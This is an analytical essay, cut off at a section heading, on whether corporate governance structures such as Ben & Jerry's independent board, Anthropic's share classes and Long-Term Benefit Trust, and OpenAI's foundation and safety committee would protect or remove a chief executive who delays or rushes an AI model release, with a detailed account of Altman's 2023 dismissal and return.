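In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, leaving two with links to the parent company and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum said its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", as Marrow reported in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

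Mittal has since sued Unilever for defamation. She alleges that it tried to make her leave by threatening to say publicly that she was leaving because of financial misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026). If that is true, an owner who cannot remove a director can still put heavy pressure on her to resign.

The directors challenged Magnum's changes in their existing lawsuit. On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven claims and part of an eighth, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). He found that the merger agreement did not give the independent directors or the company's charitable foundation the right to sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, even over how directors are appointed and removed. The plaintiffs had warned that this reading would leave Unilever to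 police itself. The ruling did not settle why Stever left, because it concerned who could sue.

Some claims about money and control of the company continue. Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's said it had selected three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen called the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they gave Ben & Jerry's the governance the merger agreement required (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

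The independent directors had one of the strongest written protections against removal of any board, but on Castel's reading they could not sue on the company's behalf to enforce it. Anyone drafting a similar safeguard would need to name someone outside the owner's control who can sue when the owner breaks it, and to fund the lawsuit.

### Whether guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter of Harvard Law School call the independent directors "mission guardians", meaning self-appointed people who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. Critics of such arrangements usually expect guardians to do too little, because guardians gain nothing personally from pursuing the mission and face constant pressure from founders, investors and employees who own shares.

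Fried and Reiter accept that danger but argue that guardians may also do too much, because investors cannot replace them and they are not rewarded for success. Guardians can therefore take a stand that loses investors a lot of money and also damages the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Their examples are Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. Anthropic is the only other company they count as having such guardians, though its investors can remove them by a large enough majority.

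The facts strongly support the argument that the directors defeated their own purpose, since Zinger exchanged a licence that was about to expire for permanent rights. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. But the facts also fit the opposite explanation, that the board had too little power. If it had been able to stop Unilever from transferring the trademarks, Zinger's sales would have ended in 2022. Unilever's investors might then have suffered more, but the directors would have achieved what they wanted.

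Fried and Reiter also argue that the decision was outside the board's authority, because the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability and charity and was described in its articles as "nonpartisan". This argument is less convincing, because the same articles mention eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities", and the mission statement that van den Hoek quotes includes support for nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice. Reasonable directors could disagree about whether those words covered the decision. A promise to develop AI for humanity's benefit leaves at least as much room for disagreement.

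Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes the paper covers. He does not say which dispute or which side. His involvement is a reason to be careful with the paper's often harsh judgements of the directors' motives, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Van den Hoek reads the same history much more favourably. She found that control over who sat on the board was "surprisingly resilient" and protected the social mission far better than Unilever's contractual promises about its conduct. She wrote this in 2025, before Magnum's changes emptied the board, but the arrangement still worked for about twenty years, longer than almost any chief executive keeps the job. A safeguard that lasted as long at an AI company would cover many generations of models.

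The strength of the evidence from those twenty years depends on how often the board opposed something Unilever badly wanted. Keeping the Waterbury plant open was a real concession, but flavours with political names probably helped sales. The dispute over Israel was the first to seriously embarrass Unilever's main business, and Unilever overrode the board within a year.

### Companies that foundations control

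Charitable trusts and foundations have controlled large companies for decades without a comparable crisis. The Hershey Trust holds about 80% of the votes at Hershey, the American chocolate company, and a foundation chooses most of the shareholder-elected directors at Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker. Fried and Reiter argue that these examples should not reassure investors in AI companies, because the trust and the foundation want much the same thing as other shareholders.

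The Hershey Trust supports a school with income from the chocolate company, so its trustees would breach their duty if they let Hershey put other goals ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation can meet one of its four objectives, providing a stable basis for the company's business and research, by keeping control of the company. Its other objectives are to support medical research, diabetes care in Danish hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes, which all require money from the company. A foundation whose only purpose is to make AI safe may have to stop the company it controls from earning money. Bosch and Patagonia also have controlling bodies with a mission, but Fried and Reiter exclude them because neither company has outside investors to override.

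In 2002, the Hershey trustees tried to sell the chocolate company. Employees, residents and Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed the sale, and the trustees gave it up, although other shareholders would have profited from it.

Foundation control can still help an executive whose caution will eventually benefit the company. No one can take over Novo Nordisk without its foundation's agreement, and an activist investor is unlikely to win a vote. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish companies with foundation owners replaced their managers less often and borrowed less than other companies.

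That protection lasts only while the foundation is satisfied. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half from its peak, the company replaced its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen. The foundation wanted faster change than the board did, and later that year the chair and six other directors left. Foundation control had shielded executives from ordinary investors by giving one owner the power to dismiss them. An AI executive at a company with a similar owner would need that owner to care about safety as much as the Novo Nordisk Foundation cares about Novo Nordisk's commercial health.

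### What chosen cases can prove

The CVS case shows that a listed company can give up a profitable product without its chief executive losing his job, and the Ben & Jerry's case shows that an owner can get around a promise of permanent independence. Neither case shows how common such outcomes are. People remember these cases because something dramatic happened, so a list like this is unlikely to include companies that quietly dropped a harmful product or quietly kept one.

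Fried and Reiter's count of two failures among three companies has the same weakness. If each arrangement of this kind had only a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others, two or more of the three would still fail about 22% of the time. The count also depends on how they define a guardian, since including Hershey and Novo Nordisk would reduce the failure rate to two in five. They acknowledge that such arrangements might work indefinitely at other companies. Their prediction that few companies will deliberately adopt fully protected guardians is easier to defend than a claim that such guardians usually fail.

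It is also hard to tell from a case why an executive was dismissed. Faber's supporters can say that investors punished him for his principles, while his critics can say that any chief executive with those returns would have been dismissed. The best comparison is an executive in the same industry with poor results and no social programme, such as Bernardo Hees, chief executive of Kraft Heinz, the cost-cutting company that tried to buy Unilever. In February 2019 Kraft Heinz wrote down the value of its brands and other assets by $15.4 billion, and two months later it announced that Hees would leave.

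## What the founding documents of AI companies protect

Unilever had little power to remove the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, but those directors could not choose the chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a body with a public purpose more power than those directors had. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, a foundation appoints all of OpenAI's, and at both companies the directors can dismiss the chief executive. Whether this protects an executive who holds back a model, or restrains one who releases it too soon, depends on who else has votes and who can change the rules.

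### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, amended it a week later and listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company's unusual voting rules now apply to public shareholders.

Companies that give their founders supervoting shares usually have two classes of stock. Lichtenberg (2026) counts five classes at Anthropic, only one of which the public can buy, in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. In the table, "general votes" are votes on everything shareholders decide except the board seats that the trust fills.

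| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | 49.9% of general votes, at one vote per share |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
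| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Classes F and T consist of one share each. Shares in Classes E, F and T carry no right to the company's profits, so their holders' votes do not depend on how much money they have invested.

The seven co-founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, in which each has one vote. Any four of them can decide how the share votes on most matters, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Some decisions need a larger majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which summarises the final prospectus. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore cannot use the share without the support of at least three colleagues. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, is one of the seven.

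Issuing more shares does not dilute the 50.1%, because the weight of the Class F share adjusts to the number of other votes. The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the voting power, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. When all seven agree, they have about 61% of the general votes.

The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic created the trust to help ensure that the board balances investors' returns with the company's public purpose. The trustees do not vote on ordinary shareholder matters or set the company's strategy. They also cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They can only elect and remove the directors who could.

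### The failsafe

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the trust could elect more directors over time. A failsafe let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic justified this as a way to correct mistakes in an untested design.

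Outsiders found it hard to tell how strong the trust was. A LessWrong forum post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, concluded from an earlier charter that the company could not take away the trust's powers while the Class T stock existed. Its author admitted that this reading "seems crazy", and it is hard to reconcile with the failsafe. As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

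The listing changed who can use the failsafe. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the final say over the trust has moved from outside investors to the people who work at the company. Employees other than the founders have Class E shares, which carry votes on limited matters but no financial rights.

This change clearly helps a cautious executive, because the investors who lose most from a delay can no longer abolish the trust, which might support the delay. It is much less welcome to anyone who wants the trust to restrain the executive, because he is one of the founders who can help overrule the trust, and he leads the employees whose votes the founders would need.

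### If public investors try to dismiss the chief executive

Suppose Amodei holds back a new model for nine months. Revenue falls, a rival takes several of Anthropic's largest customers, and nearly all the public investors want a new chief executive.

They cannot dismiss him themselves, so they nominate candidates for the three board seats that the trust does not fill. If four founders direct the Class F share against these candidates, they lose even if every public shareholder votes for them. Before the sale, Anthropic warned investors in a filing, quoted by Lichtenberg, that holders of Class A shares generally cannot affect the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote". UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports a further warning that the structure could obstruct an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors.

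The investors have a chance only if the founders cannot agree. When no majority of founders supports an instruction, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Challengers who win 70% of the Class A votes would then also win 70% of the Class F votes and take all three seats. But seven people who all vote yes or no cannot tie, so a deadlock can happen only if someone abstains, is absent or has left Founder LLC.

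Even if the investors won the three seats, they would need a fourth director's vote to dismiss Amodei. The trust chose the other four directors, and the investors cannot remove them. The investors would have to persuade at least one of the four that the delay was a mistake.

A hostile buyer who bought every Class A share on the market would still have less than half the general votes and no say over the trust's four seats. This rules out the sequence in Stein's theory in which a weak quarter leads to a cheap takeover and a new chief executive. Amodei is far better protected against dismissal by shareholders than any executive at Danone, Etsy or Unilever.

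This protection is weaker against the board, and it was the boards of Danone and Etsy that dismissed their chief executives. Any four of Anthropic's seven directors could vote to dismiss Amodei. The founders could later replace up to three of those four, but not any whom the trust had elected. Investors who cannot win a shareholder vote can still warn directors about a falling share price, the cost of raising more money and the loss of employees. Amodei's job would then depend on whether the trust had chosen directors who would still support him after hearing these warnings.

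### If the trust tries to dismiss him

Now suppose Amodei releases the model even though the safety team has told him it is dangerous. The trustees find out and decide he should be removed.

If Amodei acted recklessly as chief executive, the trustees would first ask the four Class T directors to dismiss him. Four votes are enough on a board of seven, even if Amodei, his sister and the remaining director vote against. If the four refuse, the trustees can remove them and elect replacements who will. Neither the founders nor the public investors can vote on those seats. On paper, the trust can have him dismissed within days.

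Amodei could defend himself with the failsafe, but he would need the support of most of his co-founders and enough employees, and organising them would take time. Meanwhile, the new chief executive could withdraw the model. If the founders and employees then changed or abolished the trust, a new board could bring Amodei back and release the model again.

The employees would take sides. A fight over the chief executive would probably lower the value of their shares, and they know him, whereas few are likely to know the trustees. But many joined the company because it promised to be careful, and some would have worked on the safety tests he ignored. The directors who dismissed him would have to explain their reasons to the employees quickly and in some detail. OpenAI's directors failed to do this in 2023, when staff had no formal vote.

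The failsafe would work the same way for a cautious chief executive. If the trustees thought that a long delay would let a hostile government's developers take the lead, and wanted to replace Amodei with somebody faster, the founders and employees could protect him. The failsafe therefore protects an executive whose colleagues are loyal to him, whatever he has done about safety. It comes close to entrenching the founders as a group, but not any one of them, because a chief executive cannot use it if his co-founders have abandoned him.

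Much also depends on the trustees, who fill four of the trust's five seats. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That seems fair, since none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. But the trust's most important task is to choose directors and recognise when they have failed, and people who have run large institutions may do that better than a specialist.

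The trustees would probably have to rely on other people to tell them that something was wrong. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating and governance committee. It has put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee. She has only one vote on the board, but she chairs its meetings and helps oversee how it works, which would make it harder for other directors to discuss her brother's dismissal in private.

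### After the founders leave

Once Founder LLC has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, according to Libnanews. At the end of it, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The Class A shareholders then decide general matters and elect the three directors the trust does not choose.

At that point the board becomes staggered. KSL reports that the directors will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years. If the three seats open to investors are each in a different group, investors will need three annual meetings to win them all, and will still hold only a minority of the board. The trust keeps its four seats because the Class T share does not expire.

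A later chief executive who was not a founder would have much less protection than Amodei. She could not count on 50.1% of the general votes, and her job would depend on the trust's directors. That may be the best arrangement for safety if the trust does its work well, because she could resist investors but not the trust. If the trust became timid or sided with investors, she would have no other support.

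Anthropic has also planned for the case where the Class T share passes to someone who does not support its mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but this protection is weak because Delaware applies a lenient test to directors' decisions about public benefit.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money and left the rest for the nonprofit. By 2025 it needed much more capital, and the Japanese investor SoftBank made $10 billion of a planned $30 billion investment conditional on OpenAI removing the caps. That October OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, with no limit on returns.

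The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the company, plus a warrant that could bring it more shares. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. The foundation's power over the board comes from its special rights to appoint and replace the company's directors rather than from its 26% stake.

An investor angry about a delay therefore could not elect a new OpenAI board to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. The foundation could do so for any reason it thought served its mission, including that Altman had ignored a danger. OpenAI has no Class F share for its founders and no vote for its employees, so on paper the foundation is less constrained than Anthropic's trust.

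But OpenAI's foundation and company had almost the same directors at the time of the conversion. Everyone on the foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. To replace the company's directors for approving a release, much the same people would have to decide that they had been wrong. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company's board, so overruling it would be less embarrassing for them, but they also know less about the company's business.

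OpenAI's conversion shows that written protections can fail under financial pressure. SoftBank had no right to vote on the company's structure, but it could withhold money that OpenAI wanted. The profit caps that were part of OpenAI's founding bargain with the public lasted six years.

### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI needed to satisfy both before it could change what its nonprofit owned. OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with little control over the business. The two offices negotiated changes that preserved some of the nonprofit's power.

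The condition most relevant to a chief executive requires the directors of OpenAI Group to put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits on matters of safety and security, rather than balance the two. A director who supports an expensive delay for safety does not have to show that it will eventually be profitable. Ordinary PBC law allows a board to give safety priority but does not require it.

The attorneys general also obtained regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, 21 days' notice before major changes to the nonprofit's rights, and the right to hire experts at OpenAI's expense. The notice period would give them three weeks to object if the foundation ever decided to give up its control of the board. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had no outside officials with similar powers to support them.

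However, an attorney general is an elected or appointed official with many other cases, and the conditions can change if both sides agree. An expert quoted in Fortune said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the October 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. This is speculation, and OpenAI has made no such request, but the SoftBank episode makes the concern reasonable. Anthropic's successful listing is some evidence against it, since investors paid more than the original price range for shares that gave them almost no control.

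### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can stop a release without dismissing anybody. It can require the company to halt the release even if management thinks the model is safe. When OpenAI converted, the committee had four members: Kolter, its chair; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former president of Sony Entertainment. Kolter could attend the company's board meetings but was not a director. The other three were directors of both the foundation and the company.

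The committee's power is useful when a chief executive wants to release an unsafe model, because the committee can block the release and leave him in his job. Dismissing him would be slow, would divide the staff and might fail. Directors might well vote to delay a successful executive's product even if they would never vote to remove him.

An executive who already wants to delay can also use the committee. She can ask it to review the model and, if it orders a halt, tell investors that she had no choice. They may still blame her for the state of the model, but they have less reason to dismiss her, because a successor would have to obey the same order.

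If the committee approves the release, however, she is worse off than if it had never met, because critics will point out that the company's own safety experts disagreed with her. The committee can halt a release but cannot keep in office an executive who is more cautious than its members. Its authority over releases also does not clearly cover the earlier decisions that make a release hard to resist, such as how much to spend on training a model or how many people to assign to testing it.

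### Whether PBC law can protect a move toward profit

Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs). Supporters of that form usually assume that it moves a business away from pure profit. Goldblatt has argued that PBC law can also protect a move toward profit at a company that began with a mission.

PBC directors must balance investors' returns with the public's interest, and the effect of that duty depends on what the organization was before. When an ordinary corporation becomes a PBC, its directors can be more generous because they can give the public's interest weight of its own. A charity's directors must serve its purpose and have no investors to consider, so if the charity transfers its work to a PBC, the new directors can be more commercial because they can give weight to investors' returns.

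The law also makes such a move hard to challenge. Suppose a PBC's directors cut safety testing from six months to three because customers are leaving, and record that they considered the public, the mission and the investors. A court will probably accept their decision, and the stockholders who can sue over how the directors balanced these interests will usually have gained from the shorter testing.

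One reply is that the attorneys general knew balancing would weaken the mission, so OpenAI's conditions exclude it from decisions about safety and security. On this reading, the shield covers a decision to charge higher prices or sell advertising, but not a decision to release a dangerous model because it would be profitable. This reply depends on a clear line between the two kinds of decision. The company can describe a cut to its testing budget as an ordinary financial choice, although fewer tests will make the next model look safer than it is.

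The argument also has less force against Anthropic, which was never a charity. For a start-up that needs billions of dollars from investors, the realistic alternative to a PBC is usually an ordinary corporation, whose board would find it harder to refuse those investors. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. He said Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum.

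Both sides can accept that PBC law gives directors discretion and rarely interferes with how they use it. The effect on safety therefore depends on who appoints the directors. PBC status protects a chief executive only indirectly, by making it easier for a sympathetic board to keep her. There are few precedents for how such a board behaves under severe pressure, because the listed PBCs before Anthropic, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and sell much less dangerous products.

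### Founders with most of the votes

Other large AI developers rely on the founder's own votes rather than on a trust or foundation. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave their founders shares with extra votes long before the current competition in AI. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, did the same for Musk before it listed in June 2026.

| Company | Who has the decisive votes | Who could remove a chief executive who held back | Who could remove one who did not |
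|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive | Nobody, against his lasting opposition | Nobody, against his lasting opposition |
| Alphabet | The founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | The board, with the founders' support | The board, with the founders' support |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, founder and chief executive | Nobody, against his lasting opposition | Nobody, against his lasting opposition |

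The directors of Meta or SpaceX could vote to dismiss the founder, but he could then use his shares to replace them. Of these three companies, only Alphabet has a chief executive who does not control the shareholder vote. Sundar Pichai is an employee, and Page and Brin, who do control it, can protect or abandon him. He has no protection against them, but they could restrain him in a way that nobody can restrain Zuckerberg.

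Meta is the clearest example of the risk of giving one person both voting control and the chief executive's job. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. For years it had resisted shareholders who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings, and they could not win a vote without Zuckerberg's support. Even with enough votes, ordinary shareholders might not have forced a change, since many of them were making a great deal of money from the company. But Zuckerberg's voting control would also have let him spend heavily on children's safety whatever other investors thought, so a lack of protection from them cannot explain why he did not.

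Anthropic has spread the founders' power among seven people, which makes such a result less likely but still possible. The seven have worked together for years, left OpenAI together and own similar stakes. Four of them could stop supporting a colleague who had become reckless, but they could also come to share his mistakes, particularly about how far ahead their rivals are.

Founders do not seem to give up much for this kind of control. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg reports. Since 1980, newly listed technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders with the best companies can demand the most votes,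 so the votes may not have caused the better returns. But the figures suggest that a founder who wants protection from investors can often get it if she asks before the company lists, while investors are competing to buy.

### Whistleblowers, auditors and the White House accord

A trust or a safety committee can act only on what it knows, and the employees who test a model are the most likely to know that it is dangerous. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can investigate. The danger must be specific and substantial, and the law is aimed at catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or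 cause more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously inside the company.

Anthropic's listing also brings federal protections. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids a listed company to retaliate against an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is fraud against shareholders. An Anthropic researcher could rely on that law if she reports that she thinks the company lied to investors about its safety tests, but not if her only concern is that the model is too dangerous to release.

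These laws help a cautious chief executive learn about problems, and they help a board or trust find out about a careless chief executive. They do little to keep a chief executive in her job, because they protect people who disclose information, and she is usually at risk because of a decision she made. An executive who tells the attorney general about a danger may have a claim if the board then dismisses her, but one who is dismissed after quietly delaying a model and missing her revenue target probably does not.

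Securities law gives an executive who is dismissed a little more protection. A listed American company must announce a chief executive's departure within four business days, but it need not explain why. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. A director who opposed the dismissal of a cautious executive could therefore make the reason public by resigning. But she would lose her vote, and the board would become more united against the delay.

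Audit duties mostly concern money. Every listed company needs an outside auditor to check its accounts. Anthropic's auditor could object if the company hid a large liability, but the auditor has no duty to judge whether a model is safe. California's law requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and disclose how they used outside evaluators, but it does not require an independent safety audit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, since companies that have signed its safety chapter promise to use independent evaluators in many cases.

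The White House accord of September 2026 could extend this kind of check. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor's written warning would help a chief executive who wanted to delay a release, because directors would find it awkward to dismiss her for agreeing with it. It would equally help directors who wanted to stop a release. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company can ignore its auditor. None of the accord's commitments protects a chief executive from dismissal.

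A chief executive has the best legal argument for refusing to release a model when the release would break the law. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If Anthropic's framework rules out releasing a model that has failed certain tests, the chief executive can tell the directors that by ordering the release they would be choosing to violate a statute, and the business judgment rule does not protect that choice. California's labour code also forbids employers to punish employees for refusing to take part in breaking the law, and a chief executive is usually an employee. If the directors dismissed her for refusing, she could sue.

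She would probably win money rather than her job, and only after a long case. The company also writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and explains why. A board that wants the model released can therefore weaken the framework and then dismiss her.

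## How OpenAI and Nvidia lost and reinstated their chief executives

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and Nvidia's board accepted Jensen Huang's resignation in November 2026. Both men had their jobs back within two weeks. OpenAI's directors accused Altman of not being candid with them, and the dispute at Nvidia concerned Huang's personal conduct and national security, so neither case is a clear example of an executive losing his job for being careful about safety. But in both cases the directors had the legal power to part with a chief executive and could not make the decision last once staff, investors or the government wanted him back.

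### OpenAI's board in 2023

In 2023, two years before OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, its nonprofit board controlled the whole business. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission and elected their own successors, so investors could not vote to replace them. OpenAI had advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman* reports that Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into the company since 2019 and supplies the computing power for its models. In 2023, however, Microsoft had no seat on the board.

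Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. Any four members could dismiss Altman. Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had considered dismissing him for at least a year, but that it was not feasible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman. That balance changed when several directors left in quick succession.

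### From dismissal to return

On Thursday 16 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document, according to The Verge Today (2026), and the next day the board announced that it had dismissed Altman. It said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. It also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

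OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in substance, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Her answer is defensible for a nonprofit director whose duty is to humanity rather than to a business, but it was unlikely to win over employees who stood to lose their jobs and much of their wealth. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

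The directors also looked for new leaders outside the company. That weekend, according to Sutskever, they discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board. Sutskever opposed the idea but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

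By Sunday night, negotiations over Altman's return had failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. Within hours, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft and offered jobs to OpenAI employees who wanted to join them.

On Monday 20 November, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it three days after helping to dismiss Altman. Employees could make the threat at little risk because Microsoft already had computers and the right to use OpenAI's technology, so they could expect to resume much the same work under Altman.

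The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. If Altman returned, the sale could go ahead, but if most of the staff left, the shares might be worth very little. Carrying out their threat to leave could therefore have cost them a lot. Signing the letter was still sensible for each of them, because anyone who stayed after most of their colleagues left would have lost the money anyway.

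Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board (Fortune, 2024). His two new colleagues were Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers (Robison, 2023). Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back.

### What the directors said under oath

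Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival developer, sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose and asked the court to remove Altman. Most of the people who had taken part in Altman's dismissal gave sworn testimony in the case. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in 2026, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. She did not rule on whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

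Toner testified that no single event had led to the vote. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that the directors had seen "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. In her deposition, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner also cited his "manipulation of board processes" and complaints about his management from two of his senior executives.

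One of Toner's examples was the launch of ChatGPT, which she said the board learned about through social media, according to the Daily Journal. In the account Slashdot quotes, she found out after an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. In both accounts, management had not told the board. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had expressed "extreme concern" about this, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

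Sutskever had written a memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The memo was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Sutskever said in his deposition that he had sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions disappear.

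The deposition also exposed weaknesses in the board's case. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked her claims with the other people involved, and he did not know whether any director had. He had expected OpenAI's employees not to feel strongly about the dismissal. Looking back, he called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

Murati's testimony was more damaging to the board. She confirmed that Altman had told different people opposite things and had not always been candid with her, but described her complaints as "very much around management", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. She also said that the board's handling of the dismissal had caused "complete and utter chaos", and that she had supported his return. The directors had therefore relied on her for evidence and then made her interim chief executive,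 although she did not want Altman removed.

Altman denied the central charge, telling the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had barely explained it to him, Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI's official account is similar. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 it announced the firm's conclusion that the old board had lost trust in Altman but his conduct did not require his removal. The directors who commissioned that review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back, though Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

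None of these witnesses was neutral. Altman was a defendant, Sutskever and Murati had both founded competing companies, and Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Nevertheless, they all describe a dispute about honesty and management, and none describes an attempt to stop a particular model.

### How much of the dispute concerned safety

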